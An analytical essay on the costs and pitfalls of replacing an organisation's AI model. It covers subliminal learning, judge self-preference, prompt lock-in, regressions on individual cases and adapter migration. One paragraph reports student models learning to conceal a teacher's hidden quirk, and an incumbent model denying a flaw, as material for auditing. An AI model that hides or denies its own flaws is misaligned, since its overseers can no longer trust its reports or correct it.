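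*Beyond Owls* appeared four months later but doesn't settle the dispute, because its students also used LoRA. For its chess and French results, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, which a company that buys only a model's text may not have. But businesses often use LoRA, and a company that keeps the same standing instructions after replacing a model would preserve the conditions in which Nief and colleagues saw the effect.

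Repeated replacement could make the problem worse if each model learns from the previous one. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) measured behavioral transfer over one round of training and did not establish whether it builds up over several rounds.

The simplest protection is to include a candidate built on a different base model and train it on the original examples rather than the incumbent's answers. This guards against subliminal learning but not errors common to the whole industry. Detecting those errors requires checking answers against something other than a model, such as measured costs or an expert's judgement.

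Subliminal learning may also help to expose flaws. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports on student models that picked up a teacher's hidden quirk and described it when asked, sometimes in great detail. For some quirks, the students disclosed the quirk most often partway through training and less often later, possibly because they learned it before they learned to conceal it. An organisation could use such a student to audit an incumbent model that denies having a flaw.

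### Judges related to the incumbent

Large trials rely on AI models to grade answers, and these models tend to favour their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 doctors' questions, and each model then ranked all eight answers to each question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show which judges were right, but the eight models' answers can't all belong higher than the other models ranked them.

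Hiding the models' names doesn't reduce the bias. The judges in the main experiment didn't know which model had written what, and on a sample of 200 questions, showing them the names slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The judges seem to respond to style rather than names.

Model judges also favour answers from other models in their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of open models, with no judge grading its own answers. Judges supported answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges supported the same answers. Familiarity may explain much of this, since the effect shrank by 61% after the researchers accounted for how predictable the text was to each judge. The choice of judges changed the result of 18.5% of comparisons. *Play Favorites* (2025), which tested an older set of models,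 found little self-preference in some Claude models and a bias in Llama 3 8B against its own answers. Because the bias varies between models, an organisation needs to measure it in its own grader rather than assume a standard correction.

Shared errors cause another bias. As Kim and colleagues point out, a judge that relies on its own knowledge passes wrong answers that it would have given and fails right answers that it could not have given. It therefore underrates any model better than itself. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, the incumbent was right on 820 and the candidate on 850. Suppose the incumbent grades both by comparing their answers with its own, and the two give the same answer on 66 of the 110 requests that both get wrong. The candidate scores 84.6%, close to its true 85%, but the incumbent scores 100% instead of 82%, and the 70 requests that only the candidate got right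 count as failures.

Graders with reference documents do better than this, but both OpenAI and Verint used graders from one of the model families being compared. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking to grade models in the GPT-5 series. They applied the same graders before and after release, so any leniency would affect both the forecast and the measured rates of misbehaviour, but the true rates could be higher than either.

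Verint's grader ran on Claude 4 Sonnet, and the incumbent and two of the candidates were also Claude models. A bias toward Claude would have helped the incumbent, so Casey and colleagues may have underestimated the gains from Qwen and Nova 2 Lite. Such a bias might also have contributed to the rejection of Nova Lite and Gemma 3, which scored only slightly above the incumbent.

Verint's check against hand-marked answers is a good remedy, and it works better if people mark enough answers from each model to measure the grader's errors on each one separately. It also helps to use a grader from a different model family than the models being compared. In the example, people could instead grade only the 154 requests on which the two models' answers differ. At $8 each, that would cost about $1,200 and settle which model is more often right, though it would miss the 66 errors that they share.

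The optimistic argument depends on an incumbent model having little influence over its own replacement, which is less true of a model with wide responsibility. If the purchasing model also writes the monthly reports, chooses the measures of success or selects the grading software, its owner judges it on evidence it helped to produce. Chief executives have a similar advantage when they help to choose directors. The remedy is to have someone else, with separate access to the records, run the trial.

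### Which work a trial can cover

How much a trial can settle depends on how soon results appear, whether the work repeats, and whether anyone can check the results independently.

| Kind of work | Most useful trial | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks with checkable answers, such as reading invoices | Shadow deployment | Very rare failures and errors that every model makes |
| Short tasks that depend on people's reactions, such as customer advice | A/B test | Effects that appear after the test or that the metric misses |
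| Long tasks inside software, such as a coding project | Simulation, then a small share of real work | Errors in the simulator and behaviour that changes in tests |
| Long work in separate units, such as purchasing for many product lines | Real control of a few units | Results slower than the trial and effects between units |
| Decisions for the whole company, such as a merger | Comparison of proposals and scored forecasts | What would have happened under the other model's choice |

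A chief executive does a good deal of the last kind of work, while most current uses of AI fall into the first three. An organisation can influence which kind its model does. If people make the company-wide decisions and the purchasing model handles each product line separately, the manufacturer can give a candidate a few lines and compare it with the incumbent on the rest. If one model negotiates a single contract for every line, the manufacturer may get better prices but has no separate lines to use as a control group.

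## Prompts and workflows tuned to one model

Some lock-in is deliberate. *Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) describes how managers make themselves costly to replace by spending the company's money on things that are worth more under them than under any successor. An executive who knows railways might upgrade the company's railway when shareholders would gain more from a dividend, because a bigger railway makes a railway expert harder to replace. A secretary can also become harder to replace by filing records in a way nobody else understands.

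In their model, the incumbent's advantage in profit over the best available successor is

(*a* − *b*) × *B*(*I*)

where *a* is the incumbent's skill at managing the investment, *b* is the successor's, and *B*(*I*) is the profit per unit of skill from an investment of size *I*. If *a* is larger than *b*, the gap widens as the investment grows. The cost of the investment has dropped out, because replacing the manager won't bring the money back. A wider gap lets the manager bargain for higher pay. Since most managers own only a small share of the company, they gain by investing more than is good for shareholders.

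The investment also has to be hard to reverse. Hiring extra workers gives a manager little protection because a successor can dismiss them, but a specialised plant that would sell only at a large loss gives much more. Personal loyalty also protects managers. Shleifer and Vishny mention that the director Steven Spielberg threatened to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross left as chief executive.

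### Fitting a system to one model

Engineers and staff make similar investments when they adapt their work to the quirks of an AI model:

- They add instructions to the prompt that correct the incumbent's particular mistakes.
- They write parsers, programs that pick out the useful parts of an answer, to suit the incumbent's usual layout.
- They set time limits and retries to suit its speed and its typical failures.
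- They learn which of its answers need checking.

Work on prompts and workflows is model-specific if it is less useful with any other model, and it is hard to reverse because the organisation can't recover the hours spent on it.

The managers in Shleifer and Vishny's account want to become hard to replace, but a model can become so through routine fixes to its prompt. An engineer adds a line to fix a problem, and after two years the prompt has 200 such lines, each of which may have been worth adding. Shleifer and Vishny similarly accept that most investments in a manager's strengths probably benefit shareholders, even though they entrench the manager.

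Shleifer and Vishny suggest that generous severance pay could reduce a manager's wish to become irreplaceable, but this doesn't help with prompts because no such motive is involved. Their other main remedy, a firm limit on what each division may invest, works whatever the motive. An engineering team could apply a mild version by asking whether each fix would also help with another model.

Model-specific work can also bias a trial. Suppose that, without tuning, the incumbent answers 80% of requests correctly and the candidate 85%. Two years of work on the prompt have raised the incumbent to 88%, but the same prompt raises the candidate only to 87%. A trial with the existing prompt favours the incumbent, although the candidate might reach 93% with a prompt of its own. To compare the two fairly, engineers have to tune the candidate too. Each additional candidate adds to that work, and copying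 the models doesn't reduce it.

### Better on average, worse on some cases

Negative flips, the requests that only the incumbent gets right, don't show up in an average, because the average reports only the balance:

change in accuracy = share of cases fixed − share of cases broken

A candidate model that fixes 3% of cases and breaks none gains three percentage points. One that fixes 13% and breaks 10% gains the same amount but will cause far more complaints.

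In one example from *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026), Alibaba's Qwen2.5 was asked for the loudest animal on Earth and gave the expected answer, the blue whale. Its successor, Qwen3, scores higher on average but answered "howler monkey".

Other parts of an AI system behave the same way. Many systems look up documents before the model answers, and Irankhah and Arif (2026), in *RAGFlip*, studied the effects of upgrading that search. On 3,452 questions, an older keyword method put a relevant passage in its top ten results for 1,600 questions, and a newer method, E5, did so for 2,959. E5 succeeded on 1,422 questions that the older method had missed, but missed 63 that the older method had got right. When only the top result counted, E5 lost 29% of the older method's successes, though it still did much better overall.

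Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured negative flips in three of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They used 900 public test items: 500 knowledge questions, 100 olympiad mathematics problems and 300 tasks that require following exact instructions. They gave each item to each model 50 times, changing only the model's name in the request. They counted an item as reliably better or worse only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. As a check, they repeated the analysis with the labels showing which model had produced each answer shuffled, and found no reliable changes.

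| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
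| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

All nine comparisons include both gains and losses. The average score rose in six of them, but in each of those, between 4.4% and 8.3% of items became reliably worse. An organisation that looked only at the average would have approved all six upgrades without knowing about these losses.

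The rates are probably higher than most organisations would see. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models sometimes fail, because an item every model always gets right can't reveal a change. A model that reads invoices almost perfectly has less room to improve or get worse.

When Xu and Wu took a single answer per item from each model, 175 items across the nine comparisons seemed to have gone from right to wrong. Only 87 of those were reliable losses, and the single answers missed another 115. A shadow deployment that runs each request once can therefore estimate how often the candidate is right, but it doesn't reliably identify the requests the candidate handles worse. To find those, an engineer has to run the important requests many times.

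### When a parser turns a quirk into a failure

Almost all of the 3.9-point fall in instruction-following between GPT-5.5 and Sol came from differences in surface format. The test has a strict check, which applies each rule to the answer exactly as the model wrote it, and a loose check, which first removes some of these differences. On the loose check, the score fell by only 0.04 points. Out of 15,000 answers from each model, the number that failed only on format rose from 771 to 1,352, while the number that failed for other reasons went from 4,528 to 4,534.

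Whether such a change matters depends on whether a person or a program reads the answer. Suppose a company's prompt asks for a delivery date on a line by itself, and a parser copies that line into a database. The incumbent model writes the date in plain text, but the candidate writes it in bold, so the line begins with two asterisks and the parser rejects it. The date never reaches the database, though a person reading the answer would hardly notice the difference.

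This kind of loss is part of replacement cost rather than a difference in quality, because an engineer can remove it by making the parser ignore asterisks. If a trial sends the candidate's answers through the old parser, the loss will look like a fault in the model. The organisation can avoid this mistake by grading each answer twice, once as the parser interprets it and once as a person would. If the second grade is much higher, the parser needs fixing. Format can still matter for its own sake, as when a court accepts filings only in a fixed layout.

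Time limits and budgets can fail in the same way. On the instruction tasks, an average request used 36% more tokens (the fragments of text by which providers usually charge) with Sol than with GPT-5.5. The longest requests grew more. 95% of requests stayed under about 3,300 tokens with GPT-5.5 and under about 5,600 with Sol. A 4,000-token limit set to suit GPT-5.5 would have begun cutting off answers after the upgrade.

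### Sending risky cases back to the old model

One way to avoid negative flips is to keep the old model running and send it the requests that the new one is most likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tested whether anyone can predict which requests those are. They used open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (weights), much smaller than the leading commercial models, and focused on five updates within the same model family.

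The researchers tried using the new model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its own answer, as a warning sign. They also measured how much the old and new models disagreed, for example by checking the probability each assigned to the other's answer. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the models helped more often on harder mathematics and code. No signal was best for every task or every update.

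The warnings were also weaker under realistic conditions. On one multiple-choice test, Sheng and Lu first looked only at questions that the old model had answered correctly. Among these, the new model's confidence distinguished a negative flip from another question 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In live use, nobody knows which questions the old model would have got right. When the researchers included all questions, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, probably because the new model's confidence is also low on questions that both models get wrong.

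Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the three cases they discuss, the better signal caught between 29% and 40% of the negative flips. Only one case showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points (about three problems) on a 164-problem coding test. In general, the old model also gets wrong some returned requests that the new one would have got right. Sheng and Lu picked the signals after seeing the results, so an organisation choosing in advance might do worse.

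Irankhah and Arif found a similar trade-off when they combined the old and new search methods. One way of merging the results cut broken questions from 63 to 12, but also cut the net gain over the old method from 1,359 questions to 997.

Sending requests back to the old model therefore looks most useful where a new failure does much more harm than an old one, as it might in a hospital. The signals rely on a model's internal probabilities and activity, which companies that rent a closed model usually can't see. The old model must also stay available, so this can make a replacement easier when an organisation chooses it, but not when the old model's retirement forces it.

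### How well old prompts carry over

Researchers disagree about how much an organisation loses by keeping its old prompt. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, found large losses. They took prompts written for OpenAI's GPT-4o and used them unchanged on its stronger model o3. They then adapted the prompts with their own method. It compares pairs of prompts that do well on the two models, has a language model summarise the differences, and rewrites other prompts accordingly. The table gives the share of programming problems solved at the first attempt on five tests:

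| Test | GPT-4o | o3 with the old prompt | o3 with the adapted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 91.1% | 92.3% | 97.2% |
| MBPP | 79.8% | 77.9% | 80.4% |
| APPS | 12.0% | 32.7% | 36.4% |
| xCodeEval | 37.0% | 66.0% | 74.8% |
| CodeContests | 5.5% | 48.6% | 56.4% |

On the two easier tests, HumanEval and MBPP, keeping the old prompt lost most or all of the benefit of switching models. On the three harder tests, o3 was so much better than GPT-4o that roughly 80% of the benefit came without changing the prompt.

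The loss can be much greater when the new model is weaker. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 68.7% on HumanEval with GPT-5's best prompt and 79.5% with a prompt of its own. GPT-5 scored 97.0% with Llama's best prompt, only 2.4 points below its own best score.

Losses can also appear in a working product. Tursio sells software, originally built on OpenAI's GPT-4-32k, that turns ordinary questions into database searches. Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) report in *Prompt Migration* that Tursio's prompts passed all of its tests on that model, but 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and guessed less. When asked for figures "over time", it no longer put them in date order unless instructed to. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes used the wrong format or added remarks that the parser could not read.

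Tursio's engineers made their prompts more explicit. The old prompt for picking out search conditions had a few brief instructions and some examples. In the new one, the engineers specified the output format and what to write if there were no conditions, and told the model to infer any conditions the question left unstated. GPT-4.1 passed every test with the new prompts. The engineers also drew up 110 questions from customers' real use, at three levels of difficulty. For each new model, they now run these questions, rewrite the prompts that fail, and repeat until everything passes. Then they run the original tests again.

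Verint had a much easier time with its customer-service system. Casey and colleagues concluded that the prompt they developed for Claude 3 Haiku "generalizes surprisingly well across models". Qwen3-32B had trouble at first with the required XML format, which labels the parts of an answer, but adding a few correctly formatted examples to the prompt quickly fixed this.

They also tried to improve the prompt for Nova 2 Lite, and no version was clearly better overall:

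- Putting the key instructions in capitals raised the estimated share of correct answers by 2.6 points on Verint's own questions and 1.7 on the public HotpotQA set, but the uncertainty ranges for both included zero.
- Amazon's automatic prompt optimiser gained 2.5 points on Verint's questions, within the margin of error, and lost 3.3 on HotpotQA.
- MIPROv2, a research tool that searches for better prompts, gained up to 8 points on Verint's questions but none on HotpotQA. It also made the model say "I don't know" more often, in about 7% of answers on both sets, compared with 2% on Verint's questions and 4% on HotpotQA under the old prompt.

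Wang and colleagues found that automatic prompt rewriting was just as erratic with methods other than their own. MIPROv2 lowered o3's score on MBPP from 77.9% to 63.8%. Another optimiser, GEPA, lowered Llama's score on HumanEval from 68.7% to 36.0%, although it helped o3 on the same test. An organisation can use these tools to suggest prompts, but it needs to test each suggestion as carefully as it would test a new model.

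### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the teams made different comparisons. Wang and colleagues measured how far the new model fell short of its own best score, while Verint compared it with the old model. With GPT-4o's prompt, o3 scored about six points below its best on HumanEval but still one point above GPT-4o. Verint's comparison is the right one for an organisation that must leave a retiring model and wants to avoid a drop in performance. The shortfall matters more when the switch is voluntary, because it can hide most of the improvement that would justify switching.

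Tursio's comparison put newer models at a greater disadvantage than either of the other two, because its engineers had refined their prompts until GPT-4-32k passed every test. A newer model could at best equal that result. Such tests can reveal negative flips, where the new model fails a case the old one passed, but they can't show what the new model does better.

The prompts also differed in how much they left the model to infer. Verint's prompt told the model to answer only from the documents supplied, an instruction that any capable model interprets in much the same way. Tursio's old prompt relied on GPT-4-32k to infer what a user meant, and the next model interpreted users' requests differently. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that Amazon uses to extract details such as colour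 and size from product listings. The part of a prompt that explained the task carried over well between models, but the parts that fixed the output format or followed one provider's conventions often needed changing.

Amazon's results also suggest that stronger models need less adaptation. Performance was measured by F1, a score that falls when a model reports wrong details or misses correct ones. Automatic adaptation raised the small Nova Lite model's score from 75.1% to 76.5%, about the same as experts achieved by hand. It raised the larger Nova Premier's score only from 77.5% to 77.9%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it added 0.6 points and tripled the cost of each request.

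Verint also had a choice of models. Before comparing the quality of their answers, it dropped those that did badly with its prompt or format, so the remaining models were ones that happened to suit its system. This avoided re-tuning, but it can exclude a better model. Two OpenAI models failed on format, and Verint never found out how good their answers were. Its tests were also too small to rule out real gains from a better prompt. On its own 51 questions, the uncertainty ranges extended about five points either side of the estimate.

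Research on prompts in general suggests that an organisation that switches models should expect to lose the benefit of its tuning, but usually not much more. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tuned a prompt for each of 11 models and tried it on the other ten. On average, accuracy was 1.4% lower with these borrowed prompts than with the models' ordinary prompts. The organisation also can't assume that the prompt that did best in its earlier tests will do best with the new model. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites work by Cao and colleagues that found only weak agreement between models on which prompts were best, scoring 0.24 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

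So a capable candidate model will probably do a routine job adequately with the old prompt, and re-tuning will add a few points. These matter most in a long chain of steps. Tursio's software calls a model an average of 33 times to answer one question. If each call had a 1% chance of spoiling the answer, 28% of answers would be wrong.

The amount of work needed for re-tuning is uncertain. Venkataraman and colleagues estimate about 60 person-days per model by hand and two person-days with their automatic system, which took between one and six days to finish. They give the same 60 days for all five models, so the figure is probably rough. If the automatic figure holds elsewhere, an organisation could tune several candidates before comparing them, which would remove most of the bias in favour of the incumbent.

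### A customer-service example

Suppose an online shop uses a model to answer 10,000 emails a month. The incumbent makes 500 mistakes, of which 400 are in billing disputes. Staff have learned this, so they check all 1,500 billing replies before sending them. A candidate makes only 400 mistakes, but in different places:

| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in billing replies, which staff catch | 400 | 150 |
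| Mistakes in other replies, which reach customers | 100 | 250 |
| Total | 500 | 400 |

If the shop swaps the models and changes nothing else, total mistakes fall by a fifth, but the number that reach customers rises from 100 to 250. The staff's knowledge of where to look was a model-specific investment, and the shop has just lost it. To switch safely, the shop has to do more:

1. Engineers run 500 old emails through the candidate. The parser rejects 30 replies because the candidate writes a currency sign before each refund. The system automatically asks again, which used to cure the incumbent's occasional slips, but the candidate writes the sign every time. The engineers change the parser to accept it.
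2. They revise the prompt. The incumbent used to invent delivery dates, so the prompt forbids any mention of dates. The candidate follows this so literally that it won't repeat a date the courier has confirmed. The engineers now allow dates that appear in the order record.
3. The new prompt may have changed any of the answers, so people grade all 500 again.
4. The grades reveal about 12 mistakes outside billing, 10 of them in replies about orders sent in several parcels. Staff start checking those replies too, about 800 a month. This catches 200 of the 250 mistakes that would have reached customers and leaves 50.

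Five days of engineering at $800 a day cost $4,000. Two rounds of grading, at the $8 a case assumed earlier, cost $8,000, and retraining the staff costs $2,000. The total is $14,000.

If each mistake that reaches a customer costs the shop $40, cutting those mistakes from 100 to 50 a month saves $2,000. The 800 extra checks cost $1 each, so the net saving is $1,200 a month, and the shop needs nearly a year to recover its $14,000. Casey and colleagues report that Verint's models are retired roughly every 12 months. On that schedule, the shop would barely break even before it had to start again.

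A second replacement should cost less, because some of this work is useful with any model. The parser now accepts more than one format, which saves two days of engineering. The shop can also keep the 500 emails with their approved answers, so people need to grade only the new replies that differ in substance. If 150 replies differ in each round, grading costs $2,400 instead of $8,000. The whole replacement would then cost $6,800 and pay for itself in less than six months with the same monthly saving.

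## Fine-tuned models, agents and the measured cost of migration

The online shop could keep most of its prompt because a prompt is text, which any model can take as input. Fine-tuning is harder to keep because the weight changes it produces only work properly in the model they were made for.

LoRA, the add-on method of fine-tuning, shows why. A language model is a stack of layers, and in each layer grids of weights turn incoming numbers into new ones. LoRA leaves a grid *W* as it is and trains two much smaller grids, *A* and *B*, so that for an input *x* the output becomes

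*Wx* + *BAx*

If *W* has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it holds 4 million numbers, while *A* and *B* at a typical size together hold 64,000. Training sets those 64,000 numbers to adjust what this particular *W* does with its inputs. The small grids for all the layers make up an adapter.

If a developer trains the base model further without changing its structure, the old adapter still loads, but each layer now receives somewhat different inputs and the adapter's adjustments no longer suit them. If the structure changes, the adapter may not load at all. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B has 24 layers, while Qwen3-1.7B had 28, and most of the newer model's layers work differently.

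Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Heirloom*, measured the damage using the film collections of 19 people, who had each tagged between 92 and 251 films. The researchers trained a personal adapter for each of them that chose among 15 tags. They then replaced the base model, Qwen3-4B, with a further-trained version of the same structure:

| Model | Accuracy | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
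| Old model with the personal adapter | 58.9% | |
| New model with the old adapter copied over | 51.6% | 23% |
| New model, retrained on the person's tagged films | 58.3% | 17% |
| New model, trained on the old tuned model's predictions | 58.1% | 13% |
| New model with a general adapter only | 44.5% | 37% |

Retraining restored average performance, but the new model still failed on 17% of the cases the old one had got right. Some of that is chance, since two runs of identical training on the same person's films typically differed by 2 to 3 points in accuracy. So an organisation has to retest a fine-tuned model even if it repeats the training exactly.

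An organisation can reuse its training examples and tests with the new model if it kept them. If a company has deleted customer records for privacy, the adapter may be the only remaining trace of what the model learned from them. Casey and colleagues point out that a replacement is also easier to judge than a first model, because the incumbent's quality provides a benchmark.

### Carrying fine-tuning to a new base model

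An organisation that no longer has its old training examples can use the old tuned model as a teacher, as in the fourth row of the table. For each film, the old model gives a probability for each of the 15 tags, and the new adapter is trained to match those probabilities, without using the film's original tags. In three upgrades that changed the model's structure, the new model's accuracy was between 0.3 points below and 1.9 points above the old model's. Retraining on the real tags gave slightly better results, at 0.1 to 2.4 points above the old model's accuracy.

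This method can copy the old model's flaws into the new one. It also needs the old model to be running during the transfer, so a company that rents that model must finish the transfer before the provider retires it.

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tried a method that needs neither examples nor training:

new tuned model ≈ new base model + (old tuned model − old base model)

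If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.58, and the same weight is 0.47 in the new base model, the method sets it to 0.55. This works only if the weight has a similar function in both models.

The researchers moved Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3.0 onto the base version of Llama 3.1. On a test of following instructions, the score rose from 36.4% to 83.3%, slightly above the 80.5% of Meta's fine-tuned Llama 3.1. On competition mathematics, the resulting model scored only 29.9%, compared with 50.3% for Meta's version and 28.8% for the old tuned model. The method carried over the old skills, but in mathematics it missed nearly all of the improvement from Meta's newer fine-tuning.

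Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.0 for three languages and carried the changes over to a newer model. In Turkish, the new model scored 27.7% without the changes and 43.2% with them, the same as the old tuned model. In Sinhala, the new model scored 33.0% without them, above the old tuned model's 29.0%, and adding them lowered its score to 32.3%. An organisation should therefore check whether it still needs its fine-tuning, because if it doesn't, that source of lock-in disappears.

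The method can greatly reduce performance when the two models differ too much. Lin and colleagues took snapshots of the model OLMo 2 at different stages of its initial training and transferred the changes made by fine-tuning from one to another. Changes from the second-latest snapshot raised the latest one's mathematics score from 65.5% to 77.1%, slightly higher than fine-tuning it afresh did. Changes from the earliest snapshot cut the score to 19.6%.

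Mapping an adapter onto a different structure looks harder still. When Chen and colleagues tried a published method on Microsoft's Phi models, accuracy on the film tags was 8.9%, compared with 26.3% for the new model with no adapter. They had to write the software themselves from the method's equations, so errors in their implementation may explain some of the failure.

It is safer to use the old adapter as a starting point for new training. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) blend the adapter with part of the base model's own update, test 20 blends and train from the best one. Over six tasks this took 5,437 minutes, compared with 12,628 for training from scratch, and the results were about one point more accurate. Training from the unblended adapter took 6,671 minutes, so most of the time saving does not depend on the search. The paper also reports a speed-up of 8.9 times on one task,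 but that implies training from scratch took longer to reach a target score than the paper's own total for the whole job.

Xu and colleagues simulated new releases by training the base model a little further on public data, which probably changes it less than a real new generation would. Two other approaches try to avoid retraining. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) trains the adapter from the start to suit later versions of the base model. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) transfers fine-tuning between releases without any data, and recommends checking the result for new errors.

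For an organisation with many adapters, checking the retrained adapters may cost more than retraining them. Xu and colleagues give the example of a provider with 2,000 adapters that each take 4 hours to train on one graphics processor, or 8,000 hours in total. At $2 an hour, the computing would cost $16,000. Having people grade 100 answers from each adapter, at the $8 a case assumed earlier, would cost $1.6 million. Even if software graded 19 out of 20 answers, having people grade the rest would cost $80,000.

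Most of these methods also require access to the model's weights. A company that fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's service therefore usually has to pay for the training again, and can do so only if the developer offers fine-tuning on the new model.

### Kim's study of migrations on GitHub

Laboratory results provide little evidence of what organisations do when a model is retired. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) looked for such evidence on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Each saved change to a project, called a commit, has a short message. Kim searched for messages that mentioned a retired model together with words such as "migrate" or "deprecated", and found 22,555 commits dated between 2024 and September 2026, from 17,703 projects.

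Kim matched 5,139 of these to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, of which 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down. Two people independently checked a sample of 300 and judged only 62% to be genuine migrations away from the retired model. Many of the others just updated a list of models or a document. Kim used these checks to correct the main estimates.

The size of the change depended heavily on the kind of application. These are medians, with "retrieval system" meaning one that looks up documents first:

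| Application | Commits | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Agent | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieval system | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 |

The figure for fine-tuned models is based on only 62 commits. The gaps between kinds of application are also smaller among the migrations that the checkers confirmed. In that group, prompt-only applications still needed about 7 lines, but the medians for the other three kinds ranged only from 224 to 411. If fine-tuned models were as rare in that group as in the full set, it included only about three of them.

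Kim sorted the applications by what appeared in the changed code, which probably exaggerates the differences too. If a developer updates an agent by editing only the line that names the model, the edit doesn't show that the application is an agent, so it counts as prompt-only. An application is therefore more likely to count as an agent or a fine-tuned model when the change is large. The ranking is plausible, but it would be unwise to conclude that a fine-tuned model takes 100 times as much work to replace as a prompt.

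Counting lines of code also misses some of the work of replacing an agent. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists tool connections, login credentials and access rules among the costs of changing provider. Suppose a shop lets its current agent issue refunds of up to $200 without approval because it has handled thousands of them well. Giving a new agent the same permission takes one line of code, but the shop has no such record yet to justify it. Until it does, staff must approve the refunds or the shop must accept the risk.

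### Late moves to the same provider's next model

An estimated 82% of genuine migrations happened after the provider shut off the old model. The median change in the matched set came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after the announcement.

Not all of these projects had a broken product in the meantime. Of the late migrations the checkers confirmed, 40% repaired a live application, 45% were planned changes that mentioned no failure, and 14% tidied up a list of models. Emergency repairs made up roughly a third of all genuine migrations. Some of the rest may have come from projects that nobody was using.

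In 8% of genuine migrations, the failure was hard to notice because the application hid the error instead of reporting it. One app that identified dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" for every input. In other cases, changing the model name wasn't enough because the new model rejected a setting that the old one had accepted.

Of the commits that named the new model, 8% switched to a different provider, about 70% stayed with the provider that had just retired their model, and 16% added a second provider. Projects whose application had broken were no more likely to leave. Of the projects that migrated before the shutdown, 13% changed provider, compared with 7% of those that migrated after it. Kim treats these rates as the same, but the difference would make sense if developers in a hurry chose the nearest substitute.

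Replacement is clearly routine, since thousands of projects did it, most by editing a few lines, and none faced the resistance that a poor chief executive can put up. But the projects were mostly moving to the next model from the same provider, at a time the provider chose. If the optimistic argument is right, organisations will move when a better candidate appears, but many of these projects moved when the old model became unavailable. A provider can therefore be entrenched even while its individual models are replaced.

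Staying with a provider doesn't prove lock-in, because its next model may have been the best choice. Few of the projects could have known whether it was. Only 4.5% of commit messages mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, and 8% of commits changed a prompt. A six-line change may have introduced negative flips (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) that nobody measured.

Kim's data also cover only public code, which includes many hobby projects and few of the systems inside large companies. They leave out anyone who changed models without naming the old one in the commit message, and anyone who gave up on switching. They don't measure lost quality or staff time. An AI coding assistant is listed as co-author on 43% of the matched commits, so even changes of several hundred lines may have taken less human work than changes of that size usually do.

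### Notice periods

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but may give as little as two weeks for a preview. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Google publishes the earliest possible retirement date and sets the exact date later.

Migrations were late less often when customers had longer notice. After correction, 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models were late, compared with 66% from OpenAI's. Kim estimates that multiplying the notice by 2.7 cuts the odds of a late migration by about three-quarters, so doubling it would cut them by about 60%. If 89% of projects were late with 60 days' notice, 76% would be late with 120.

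That estimate depends heavily on one case. OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, a service for building agents, and only 13% of migrations were late. Developers had to rewrite code to leave that service, rather than just change a model name, which may have made them plan ahead. In OpenAI's other retirements, with roughly six to eight months' notice, an average of 77% of migrations were late, and for one model with 183 days' notice the share was 97%. A few more months' notice seems to help a little, but most projects still migrate late.

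The deadline also has to be firm. Google moved the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026, and developers made 23 to 29 migration commits a week from February to July, with no surge around either date. By contrast, in the week after three of Anthropic's shutdowns, the number of fixes rose to 25 times its earlier weekly level.

Past experience made little difference to how often projects were late. Among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% were late the first time and 73% were late again, though they fixed the problem sooner.

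### Abstraction layers and tests

Few projects had an abstraction layer between the application and its model, which would let a developer change the model in one place. In 94% of migrations the developer had to edit source code, and in 26% the model's name appeared in three or more of the files that needed changing.

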